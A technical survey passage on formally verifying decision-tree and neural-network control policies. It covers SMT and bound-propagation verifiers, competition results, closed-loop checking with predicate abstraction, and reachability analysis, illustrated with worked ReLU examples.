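Searches for decision trees also become slower as the permitted size increases. The table gives the time SMPMC took for three models. "None" means SMPMC proved that no tree of this size meets the threshold. Catch-5 and Rocks-6-4 require a robust tree, while Refuel-06 is a single POMDP in which a vehicle must manage its fuel.

| Nodes | Catch-5 | Refuel-06 | Rocks-6-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
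| 1 | none, 1.3 s | none, 0.5 s | none, 1.2 s |
| 3 | none, 3.4 s | none, 0.5 s | none, 16 s |
| 5 | none, 33 s | none, 2.3 s | found, 249 s |
| 7 | none, 749 s | none, 13 s | found, 216 s |
| 9 | time-out | none, 80 s | found, 1,135 s |
| 11 | time-out | found, 39 s | time-out |
| 13 | time-out | found, 76 s | found, 1,192 s |
| 15 | time-out | found, 58 s | time-out |

To prove that no tree of a given size is a solution, SMPMC has to exclude every tree of that size, so the time rises steeply as the trees get larger. For Catch-5, the last increase, from five to seven nodes, made the proof take 23 times as long. Once a solution exists, the times become irregular because the solver can stop at the first one it finds. The largest tree that Heck and colleagues proved minimal has 15 nodes, and SMPMC found it in 4.5 seconds.

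For Rocks-6-4, SMPMC timed out at 11 and 15 nodes even though solutions of those sizes exist. Any five-node policy also fits into a larger tree, since a leaf can be replaced by a test with the same action on both branches.

The five-node tree for Rocks-6-4 is the spiral policy from the previous section. It has three leaves, so it can prescribe at most three different actions, too few to specify a route through 36 cells. The robot relies on slips to cover the grid, so the proof depends on the slips in the model. If the robot never slipped, the same tree might leave some cells unvisited.

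Limiting the tree's size can also make a problem easier. Without a limit, neither SMPMC nor PAYNT solved Rocks-6-4 within 30 minutes. SMPMC also timed out on the rock-collecting POMDP with about 10¹⁰⁷⁶ assignments, but with a limit it found a five-node tree in 58 seconds. This is probably because a few variables describe the whole tree, so Z3 does not have to choose an action for each observation separately. If no tree within the limit is good enough, though, a larger one might still be, so the user has to raise the limit or drop it.

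### Why some policies have no small tree

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a large tree often reflects how the user posed the problem. Volk and colleagues computed an optimal policy for their board game, in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Its decision tree had 15 layers. They say the tree was this large because it could only test features such as the number of apples left, which were not the right ones for this game, and because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions, which produced a policy with no simple pattern.

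Fixing only one of these problems was not enough. Volk and colleagues added tests for whether a type of fruit has the most pieces left, and had PAYNT search for any policy with a small tree instead of compressing Storm's policy. Within a minute, PAYNT found the simple rule of picking the type with the most fruit left. An "unsatisfiable" result for a given tree size therefore holds only for the tests the tree may use, such as SMPMC's comparisons of one feature with a number.

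Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) add a third reason in *dtControl 2+ε*: users often insist on exactly optimal policies. Their tool accepts a small loss of value, up to ε. Where it can, it starts with several optimal actions per state instead of one, and it removes states in which the choice of action makes no difference. It then learns a tree from the remaining choices and uses Storm to check whether the loss is at most ε. If the loss is too large, the tool simplifies less and tries again.

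In one example, a robot on a hillside slides south in 10% of its moves. A decision tree that reproduces the whole optimal policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces this to 21 nodes with no loss of value, and accepting a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. For a protocol that gives five processes access to a shared resource, the older version of the tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. The new version needs only one node, because once one simple rule is applied, all remaining choices are equally good.

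Kinská and colleagues tested their tool on 38 models, most of which have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. It found trees with at most 15 nodes for 15 models at ε = 0, for 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and for 30 at ε = 10⁻². Part of the increase from 15 to 28 may be due to numerical problems that kept the tool from processing some models at ε = 0. At ε = 10⁻², a single-node tree was enough for 18 models. Such a tree gives the same action in every state, and the agent chooses at random where that action is unavailable.

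PAYNT's decision-tree tool solved only 15 of these models within 20 minutes, and nine of its trees were larger than the new tool's. This does not contradict its guarantee, because it minimises depth, not the number of nodes. The new tool builds its trees with heuristics and does not prove that they are the smallest possible. Its running times did not clearly correlate with the number of states, much like those of SMPMC, which was not part of the comparison.

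## Checking single decisions of a neural-network policy

From here on, the policy is a trained neural network, and the solver searches for an input on which it chooses badly.

### The one-step question

Suppose a robot steers using a laser range sensor. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. An obstacle is directly ahead, and the sensor's readings may be off by up to some small amount. We want to know whether any reading within that margin would make the network pick "forward".

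Marzari and colleagues use an example of this kind to define the one-step problem. Given a network *f*, a region *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of forbidden outputs, the problem is to decide whether *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for some *x* in *X*. For the robot, *Y* contains all outputs in which the score for "forward" is at least as high as the other two scores. A counterexample is a sensor reading for which the robot drives toward the obstacle.

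Checking a single decision involves only one evaluation of the network, so it requires no transition probabilities or model of the environment. This is why one-step tools are the most mature. However, a policy can pass every such check and still reach an unsafe state after several steps.

### Linear arithmetic with ReLUs

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then usually applies the function ReLU(*s*) = max(0, *s*) to each sum. The sums are linear equations, which solvers handle well. A ReLU is *active* if its input is at least 0, in which case it outputs that input, and *inactive* if its input is at most 0, in which case it outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once the case of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is one linear function and a linear-programming solver can answer the question quickly. However, *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

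A general SMT solver could treat each unit as an "or" between its two cases and leave the choice to the SAT engine, but a network with many units has far too many combinations to search. *Reluplex* (2017) instead added ReLU constraints to the theory of linear real arithmetic. Its solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent temporarily and corrects them as it runs. It splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and many units are never split.

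Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, describes its basic loop:

1. **Relax.** Search for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, this branch of the search contains no counterexample.
2. **Check.** If the values also satisfy every ReLU, return them as a counterexample.
3. **Split.** Otherwise pick a ReLU, create one subproblem in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and repeat the loop on both.

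The claim holds if every branch ends without a counterexample. Marabou also tightens bounds to keep the number of branches low. It computes a range for each unit's input, and if the input can't be negative, the unit is always active and Marabou doesn't need to split on it.

### One split proves a claim

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and the output

*z* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

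The claim is that *z* is at most 0.6. This is true because *z* stays at 0 up to *x* = 0, rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. To prove the claim, the solver assumes *z* > 0.6 and looks for a contradiction. Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that *z* = *a* − 2*b*.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the standard linear relaxation for a ReLU whose input *s* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. The output must be at least 0, at least *s*, and at most *u*(*s* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). On a graph, these three bounds form a triangle around the ReLU's bent line. The upper bound for the first unit is *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, and the lower bounds for the second are *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *x* − 0.5.

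A large *z* requires a large *a* and a small *b*. The largest *z* the relaxation allows is 0.75, at *x* = 0.5 with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0, so the relaxation fails to prove the claim. These values are not a counterexample either, because the true value of *a* at *x* = 0.5 is 0.5.

No repair of the values can succeed, because there is no counterexample. If the solver lowers *a* to 0.5, *z* drops to 0.5 and is no longer above 0.6. If it raises *x* to 0.75 to match *a*, then *b* has to be 0.25 and *z* drops to 0.25. The solver therefore has to split on a unit, and it picks the first.

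| Case | Range of *x* | *a* | *b* | Largest *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 to 1 | in the triangle | in the triangle | 0.75 |
| First unit active | 0 to 1 | equal to *x* | in a smaller triangle | 0.5 |
| First unit inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the inactive case, *x* − 0.5 is at most −0.5, so bound tightening shows that the second unit is inactive too. Both maxima are below 0.6, so one split proves the claim. If the claim had been *z* ≤ 0.4, the active case would have produced *x* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. These values satisfy both ReLUs, so they are a true counterexample.

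### Bounds without a linear program

Solving a linear program for every branch takes time. *Bound propagation* instead computes bounds layer by layer. The simplest version tracks a range for each unit. In the example, *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1 on *z*, looser than the 0.75 from the triangles.

A better version bounds each ReLU by straight lines and adjusts their slopes. The output of a ReLU with input *s* is at least α*s* for any α between 0 and 1. If we use this lower line for *b* and the same upper line as before for *a*, we get

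*z* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − 2α(*x* − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)*x* + 0.5 + α

The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 3 with α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.25, where *x* cancels out and the bound is 0.75, the same as the linear program gives. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises such bounds in gradient steps. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast and for many subproblems at once.

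The tool combines these bounds with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*. It can split on the cases of a unit, as Marabou does, or on the range of an input. In the example, plain ranges are enough to prove the claim if we cut the input into three pieces at 0.6 and 0.8. The bounds on *z* are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Exhaustive splitting on ReLUs makes it complete, if we ignore rounding errors. The literature's distinction between "exact solvers" and "bound propagation" is therefore mainly about which steps take up most of a tool's runtime. Marabou also uses bound propagation, to determine early whether ReLUs are active or inactive and to close branches.

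### Clause learning for networks

Reluplex moved the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive from the SAT engine into the theory solver. As a result, the engine could no longer learn clauses about these choices, which is one of the strengths of SMT solvers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, identify this as a reason why such solvers scale poorly to large networks. Their solver, NeuralSAT, moves the choices back to the SAT engine.

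NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable that records whether the unit is active. The SAT engine assigns these variables, and the theory solver uses bound propagation and linear programming to check whether a counterexample is still possible. A run on the example could go as follows.

1. With no variable assigned, the bound is 0.75, so there is no conflict. The engine guesses that the first unit is inactive.
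2. The theory solver infers that the second unit is inactive as well and that *z* is at most 0. This is a conflict. The engine learns the clause "the first unit is active" and withdraws its guess.
3. The clause makes the first unit active, and the bound drops to 0.5. This is another conflict, and since there is no guess left to withdraw, the answer is "unsatisfiable".

The clause saves nothing with only two units. A larger example has ten more inputs *y*₁ to *y*₁₀, each between −1 and 1, and the network adds 0.001 · ReLU(*yᵢ*) to *z* for each of them. The largest possible *z* is now 0.51. A solver that splits on the ten new units first creates 1,024 branches. None of these splits lowers the bound below 0.6, so the solver must also split on the original first unit in every branch, which gives it 2,048 branches to close.

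A solver with clause learning can make the same ten unhelpful guesses and still finish after two conflicts. Once it sets the first unit to inactive, *z* is at most 0.01 whatever the other units do. If the theory solver reports only this unit as the cause of the conflict, the learned clause applies throughout the search, which jumps back past all ten guesses, but the clause is useless elsewhere if the reported cause also includes those guesses. As in SMPMC, the benefit of clause learning depends on how small the conflicts are.

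Duong and colleagues also let NeuralSAT restart its search while keeping the learned clauses. Clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems it verified on one difficult benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT solved far more problems than Marabou and came second to α,β-CROWN on the competition's benchmarks at the time.

### The exponential worst case

Every known method takes exponential time on some networks. The problem is NP-complete, as Swisa and Katz (2025) note in *Learning to Split*. The proof turns any SAT formula with three literals per clause into a question about a ReLU network.

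The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If *q* is such an input, 1 − *q* represents its negation. For a clause with the literals *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

This value is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these values over all *m* clauses, and the question is whether it can equal *m*, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for answering such questions about all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast method for SAT. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, though, because it only requires running the network on it.

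The worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Some of the wireless policies described below have 64 ReLUs, and the property under test compares two copies of the policy, which gives 128 units and up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations of cases. Yet one solver answered every query about these policies within its ten-minute limit. It doesn't have to check most combinations individually, because bounds settle many units in advance and each closed branch rules out many combinations at once.

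### Aircraft and network controllers, 2017 to 2021

The Reluplex paper tests its method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The networks compress an existing policy rather than learning one by trial and error. One property requires a certain output to stay below a threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could, and ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark.

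In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) applied Marabou to policies trained by reinforcement learning for computer networks. They saw an opportunity for verification because these policies are small. A neural network for vision has to extract useful features from millions of pixels, but a congestion controller receives a few well-chosen measurements, such as delay and packet loss. The three policies they tested had between 20 and 384 neurons.

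Some of the failures that Eliyahu and colleagues found involve only one decision. Aurora, a congestion controller, could keep its sending rate unchanged despite heavy packet loss. DeepRM, which assigns jobs to computers, could try to start another job when processor and memory were already full. Each check took only seconds. The results apply to modified versions of the systems. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's original activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it. They also point out that some real systems have separate rules that override bad decisions.

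### Comparing two decisions of the same policy

These checks require someone to describe a situation and say which action would be wrong in it. That is difficult for reinforcement learning, because nobody has a list of correct actions. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the problem by comparing two decisions of the same policy. Their tool, diffRL, checks statements of the form

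for all *x* in *X* and all small changes *s*: *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) is within a set limit

where π is the policy and *f* measures how the action changed. A *robustness* property limits the change in either direction when all inputs vary slightly. A *monotonicity* property limits it in one direction when a particular input rises or falls. For example, a video player should not choose a much lower picture quality because its connection got faster.

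To check such a property, diffRL uses two copies of the network and links their inputs. Each copy picks the action with the highest score, and most solvers can't handle this choice directly unless the action is fixed in advance. diffRL therefore makes a separate query for each pair of actions that would violate the property. Pensieve, the video policy, has six quality levels. If a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation, there are six violating pairs, for example 1440p in the first copy and 240p in the second. The property holds exactly when all six queries are unsatisfiable, so this step adds no approximation.

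| Policy | Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | video streaming | 25 | 27,142 or 103,174 |
| CMARS | wireless allocation | 19 | about 2,200 to 3,700 |
| Aurora | congestion control | 9 | about 34,000 |

The two sizes of Pensieve earned almost the same reward in training, but about 45% fewer verification queries went unanswered for the smaller one. Longer training improved most of the policy's behaviour, but some queries that were safe for an earlier version of the network became unsafe later.

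The most striking counterexample comes from CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of users. Under light load, one version allocates 3 blocks, but changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 can raise the allocation to 29.

Passing these checks does not make a policy good. A network that always gives the same answer satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property.

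The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. For Aurora, all three solvers in the study proved all three properties when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range. With nine inputs, this region is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the full input space, so a "safe" verdict covers much less than it seems to. All three properties were false on the full space, though some of the inputs in the remaining 96% may never occur in practice.

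### No solver wins everywhere

Zangooei and colleagues compared Marabou and α,β-CROWN with Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer encoding uses a variable for each undecided ReLU that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the ReLU is active. Each query had a ten-minute limit.

- On the CMARS policies with two hidden layers, only Gurobi answered every query.
- With three hidden layers, Gurobi timed out on some queries. On one of these policies, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi.
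- On most CMARS policies, α,β-CROWN proved more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations.
- On the full input space of Aurora, only Gurobi gave answers, and these were the three counterexamples.
- Marabou could not read Pensieve's network, which splits its input into parts. For the larger Pensieve policy, only one of the other two solvers had an answer for about 60% of the queries that were resolved at all.

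Running several solvers on the same query is therefore worthwhile. The comparison may understate the speed of α,β-CROWN, which is built to use a GPU, because the study mentions only a CPU.

Marzari and colleagues find a clearer ranking. Many tools perform about equally well on an ACAS Xu property, but on policies for tasks such as CartPole and landing a simulated spacecraft, bound propagation consistently outperforms exact solvers, and its lead grows with the number of properties. These benchmarks test whether a policy is robust to sensor noise around particular states. The regions are small, which favours bound propagation because its bounds are tight there. The queries in diffRL cover much larger regions and involve two copies of the network, which probably explains why exact solvers did better on them.

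Marzari and colleagues recommend satisfiability-based solvers for finding and diagnosing failures. Developers don't have to trust the solver to use a counterexample, because they can run the network on it to check whether the failure is real. They can also add it to the training data. When an incomplete tool returns "unknown", they get neither a failure to fix nor a proof.

### Competition results and network sizes

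The 2026 edition of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Marabou did not take part. Vibecheck, a new tool developed in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. NeuralSAT was the highest-ranked tool with the architecture of an SMT solver. SuperSimple, which only searches for counterexamples with gradients and then tries bound propagation without splitting, came ninth. Its rank suggests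 that many of the problems are easy, although it entered all benchmarks and some of the tools ranked below it did not.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

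The largest benchmark network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but tools may not be able to verify every policy of that size. The person who proposes a benchmark also chooses its input regions, and a very large network can be easy to check on a tiny region around one image. The benchmark networks for control tasks are mostly small, like the policies in diffRL.

The competition has also begun to include properties that compare two decisions by the same network, which its input format could not express before the 2026 version. One of the new benchmarks contains 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu.

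### Learning where to split

Marabou offers several rules for choosing which unit to split next. The polarity rule gives priority to units whose input range is balanced around 0, because both cases then shrink the problem by a similar amount. In the example with two ReLUs, it picks the first unit, whose input ranges from −1 to 1, over the second, whose input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5.

Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make this choice. The penalty for each choice was the number of splits that followed it, divided by the largest number that could have followed. Learning from scratch didn't improve results, so they first trained the network to imitate the existing rules and then improved it using its own experience. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries.

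On the remaining 170 ACAS Xu safety queries, with a limit of one hour on a single processor, the learned rule timed out 23 times, the best fixed rule 25 times and polarity 27 times. The learned rule averaged 693 seconds per query, compared with 771 for polarity. A bad choice by the learned rule can slow a query down but can't cause a wrong verdict, because Marabou always examines both cases of a split.

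The improvement is modest. More than eight years after Reluplex, a complete solver running on one processor core with two gigabytes of memory still can't answer about one in seven of these queries within an hour, even though the networks have only 13,000 parameters.

### Finding all unsafe inputs

A single counterexample does not show whether a failure is an isolated point or part of a large region. Some tools therefore compute the whole set of inputs in *X* that lead to a forbidden output. This is harder than finding one such input. Computing the set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula.

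Marzari and colleagues report results for VCAS, a collision-avoidance task in which aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending.

| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP uses bound propagation and was about 500 times faster than the exact method. The survey lists no exact results for the other three tasks, which include CartPole and the spacecraft. On those tasks, PREMAP took 32 seconds to 11 minutes and found 75% to 79% of the unsafe region. The last two methods rely on sampling and give only probabilistic guarantees.

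Knowing most of the unsafe region is usually enough to decide where to collect more training data, but not to certify the remaining inputs as safe. On VCAS, the set that PREMAP found misses 9.2% of the unsafe region, and only the exact method can locate the missing part.

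## Checking whole runs under a neural-network policy

Checking single decisions can miss an accident because the mistake that makes it unavoidable may come several steps earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time.

In one of their benchmarks, for example, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The state consists of the gap *p* in metres and the relative speed *v*, which is negative while the gap shrinks. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks a relative acceleration of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, far more than a real car can manage. If the following car is closing in and brakes fully, the gap shrinks by another *v*²/200 metres before the speeds match, so it can avoid a collision only if *p* > *v*²/200.

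At *v* = −60, this stopping distance is 18 metres. Suppose a one-step rule requires full braking whenever the gap is below 20 metres. At a gap of 21 metres, the policy doesn't brake, which the rule allows. One step later, the gap is 15 metres. The policy now brakes fully, as the rule requires, but still hits the other car 0.36 seconds later.

To rule out such accidents, a verifier has to check the *closed loop*, the policy and its environment running together. This requires a model of how the environment responds to each action.

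### One copy of the network per step

The direct approach is *unrolling*, or bounded model checking. For each step, the formula contains the state, a copy of the network that maps the state to an action, and equations that link the action to the next state. Further constraints require the run to start in a permitted state and reach an unsafe one. A solution is a complete unsafe run, which a developer can replay. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run of this length fails.

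The formula grows quickly. A network with 100 ReLUs, unrolled over 20 steps, gives 2,000 ReLUs.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested how many steps unrolling can cover on small planning tasks in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their policies had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs each, and each problem had a 12-hour limit. In Racetrack, where a car must cross a small grid map without hitting a wall, the solver covered 12 steps for the smallest network and 7 for the largest. In the other tasks it never covered more than 7. It was much better at finding short failures. For all three Racetrack policies it found a crash after three steps, taking between 37 seconds and about five minutes.

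Induction can extend such a proof to runs of any length. The solver first shows that no run fails within *k* steps of the start. It then shows that *k* safe states in a row, starting anywhere, are always followed by another safe state. In 2021, the tool whiRL 2.0 added this method to the unrolling of learned network controllers.

The induction step ignores where runs start, so it can fail because of states that the policy never reaches. For example, the car with a gap of 15 metres and a relative speed of −60 has gaps of 9.5, 5, 1.5 and −1 metres at the next four control steps, even under full braking. The starting state and the next three are safe, but the fourth step is a collision, so induction with *k* = 4 fails even if the policy never gets into this position. A larger *k* helps, because a car that can no longer stop crashes soon, within 1.5 seconds if the gap is less than 100 metres.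 Excluding all such cars would take a *k* of about 15, and the formula would then contain about 15 copies of the network.

### Running the network in every state

If the model is finite, a program can check the policy without reasoning about the network's weights. It runs the network in the start state, adds the possible next states with their probabilities, runs the network in each of these, and continues until no new states appear. The result is a Markov chain, and a model checker such as Storm can compute its value. COOL-MC works this way. Because the policy fixes every action, this method doesn't need an over-approximation such as the induced MDP.

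This *tabulation* works for any kind of network, because the program only has to evaluate the network. Its cost depends mainly on the number of reachable states. Vinzent and colleagues tested a version for models that list the possible outcomes of an action without giving their probabilities. It checked each Racetrack policy in less than a second, but ran out of its four gigabytes of memory on all their other tasks. Tabulation also can't cover a state space with continuous quantities such as speed, unless someone first divides that space into finitely many pieces.

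### Grouping states by what is true in them

Vinzent and colleagues propose *policy predicate abstraction*, which groups together states in which the same predicates are true. A predicate is a simple statement about the state, such as *x* ≥ *y*. The method connects group *A* to group *B* if the policy can move from at least one state in *A* to at least one state in *B*. If no path leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

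This is an over-approximation. A path between groups need not match a real run, because it may enter a group at one state and leave it from another.

To decide whether to connect *A* and *B*, the method asks an SMT solver, for each action, whether there is a state *s* that meets four conditions:

- *s* is in *A*;
- the action is possible in *s*;
- the network gives this action its highest score in *s*;
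- the action leads from *s* to a state in *B*.

This query contains only one copy of the network, however long the runs are. The price is a large number of queries.

Take an example with two whole-number variables *x* and *y* between 0 and 5 and the single predicate *x* ≥ *y*. The action "decrease *x*" is possible whenever *x* ≥ *y*. It leads from *x* = *y* = 1 to *x* = 0, *y* = 1, so without a policy there is a connection from the group *x* ≥ *y* to the group *x* < *y*. Now suppose the policy has a second action, "wait", with a constant score of 0.25, and gives "decrease *x*" the score

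ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1.5)

This score rises to 0.5 at *x* = 1.5 but is never above 0 when *x* is a whole number, so the policy always waits and the connection disappears.

An exact query has to handle the network and integer variables together, which general solvers such as Z3 do slowly. Vinzent and colleagues therefore run faster tests first. They start by ignoring the network and checking whether any action leads from *A* to *B*. If none does, there is no connection. Otherwise, they let the variables take fractional values, which turns the query into one that Marabou can answer. If this relaxed query has no solution, neither does the exact one.

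In the example, Marabou could return *x* = *y* = 1.5, which is not an actual state. Branch and bound then splits the query into one with *x* ≤ 1 and one with *x* ≥ 2. The score is at most 0 in both, so neither has a solution, and branch and bound gives the exact answer without calling Z3.

With Z3 alone and none of the shortcuts, the method finished on only a few of the tested problems. The best version used Marabou with branch and bound, and took only slightly longer than a version that skipped exact answers and produced a coarser abstraction.

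Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand and added them gradually. In Racetrack, they could not prove any start state safe until the predicates separated all states, and by then the abstraction saved nothing. Tabulation is the better method for that task. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021) also targets Racetrack but takes a different approach, inferring which inputs the network can receive and then which outputs it can produce for them.

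Grouping worked better in Blocksworld, where the policy moves blocks between stacks and must not put too many on the table. The predicates could leave out move costs, and the policies were then provably safe from every start state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe.

### Finding the predicates automatically

Too few predicates make each query cover a large region, which is slow, and too many produce too many groups. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. Their method starts with no predicates and repeats these steps:

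1. **Search.** Look for a path between groups from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. **Replay the actions.** Check whether the actions on this path can lead from a real start state to a real unsafe state. If not, add predicates that describe the action that could not take place.
3. **Ask the policy.** Otherwise take one such run and evaluate the network in each of its states. If the network always picks the action on the path, the run is a real failure.
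4. **Split.** If the network picks a different action in some state *s*, add predicates that separate *s* from another state in its group where the network does pick the required action.

For example, if *s* has *x* = 3 and the other state has *x* = 7, the new predicate is *x* < 7. The method also adds the matching conditions for earlier steps, so the abstraction can track the predicate along the path.

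Step 3 tests only one run, and other runs with the same actions may be real failures. Checking them all at once would require a copy of the network for every step. The method avoids this and is still complete on finite models, because every refinement splits at least one group and the number of states is finite.

The table gives the times for policies that ignore the cost of moves, using the best version of the method and a time limit of 43,200 seconds. All are times to prove safety, except the entry marked "unsafe".

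| Task | Two layers of 16 ReLUs | Two layers of 32 | Two layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
| 6 blocks | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 s | time-out | time-out |
| Sliding tiles | unsafe, 281 s | 39,868 s | 42,286 s |

Across 27 combinations of task and network, the method proved 14 policies safe, found failures in 6, and timed out on the other 7. It reached seven of the 20 conclusive results only when it searched first among the groups that look closest to an unsafe state. The practical limit was around 80 predicates.

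The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found all six failures, in some cases much faster, but proved none of the policies safe. It received the network as ordinary constraints and had no special procedure for ReLUs.

Some of these proofs are little evidence that a policy is useful, because if the network picks an impossible action, the run stops and counts as safe. The two longest successful proofs in the table are for sliding-tile policies, which Jain, Cascioli and colleagues report never reach the goal (*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*).

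### Tree ensembles and probabilities

Policy predicate abstraction works with any policy for which a solver can answer the queries. Jain and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to score each action. Their solver, Veritas, is designed for such ensembles but accepts only conditions that limit one variable at a time, such as 2 ≤ *x* < 5.

Jain and colleagues express the other conditions as extra trees. To require *y* − *x* = 3, for example, they add a tree for each combination of values that violates it, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. The tree subtracts a large penalty from the action's score for that combination and adds 0 otherwise, so the policy can choose the action only where the condition holds. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions in these tasks involve only a few.

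They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies. The ensembles performed about as well as those policies and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Veritas was also at least ten times as fast as Z3 and the optimiser Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. However, some versions of nuXmv were faster than Veritas on two of the tasks when the policy could choose only among possible actions.

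In one of the new tasks, Jain and colleagues extend a one-step check to whole runs. The earlier check was whether a small wheeled robot would ever drive into a wall directly in front of it, and theirs is whether it will ever hit a wall several steps away. Their model replaces the robot's nonlinear sensor readings with a wider range of possible ones, so a failure in the model may not be possible in reality.

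In all of this work, "safe" means that failure is impossible. In many tasks, bad luck can make any policy fail, so the useful question is how likely failure is. In Racetrack with a slippery road, for example, the car crashes if all its actions fail, so Vinzent and colleagues left the slipping out. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to decide whether the probability of failure stays below a given limit. Repeating the check with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on that probability.

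Refinement is harder here because a single bad run no longer refutes the claim. A counterexample is a set of bad runs whose total probability exceeds the limit, and any of them may be an artefact of the abstraction. The new method found useful bounds in experiments where encodings for existing probabilistic model checkers were ineffective.

### Computing the reachable states

For continuous systems such as cars and spacecraft, most tools compute a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then another set for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed. The CartPole proofs in the first section used this approach, with boxes as the sets. If the set for one step lies inside the set for the step before, runs can never leave the earlier set, and the proof covers unlimited time.

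The sets are usually too large. Suppose the following car brakes with an acceleration of −5*v*, where *v* is its relative speed. Each 0.1-second step then halves *v*. A simple tool computes the range of *v*, derives the range of accelerations from it, and adds the two as if they were independent.

| Step | True range of *v* | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 to −18 | −20 to −18 |
| 1 | −10 to −9 | −11 to −8 |
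| 2 | −5 to −4.5 | −7 to −2.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 to −2.25 | −5.75 to 1 |

The true range shrinks, but the computed one keeps growing, because the tool also considers cars that go fast and brake gently.

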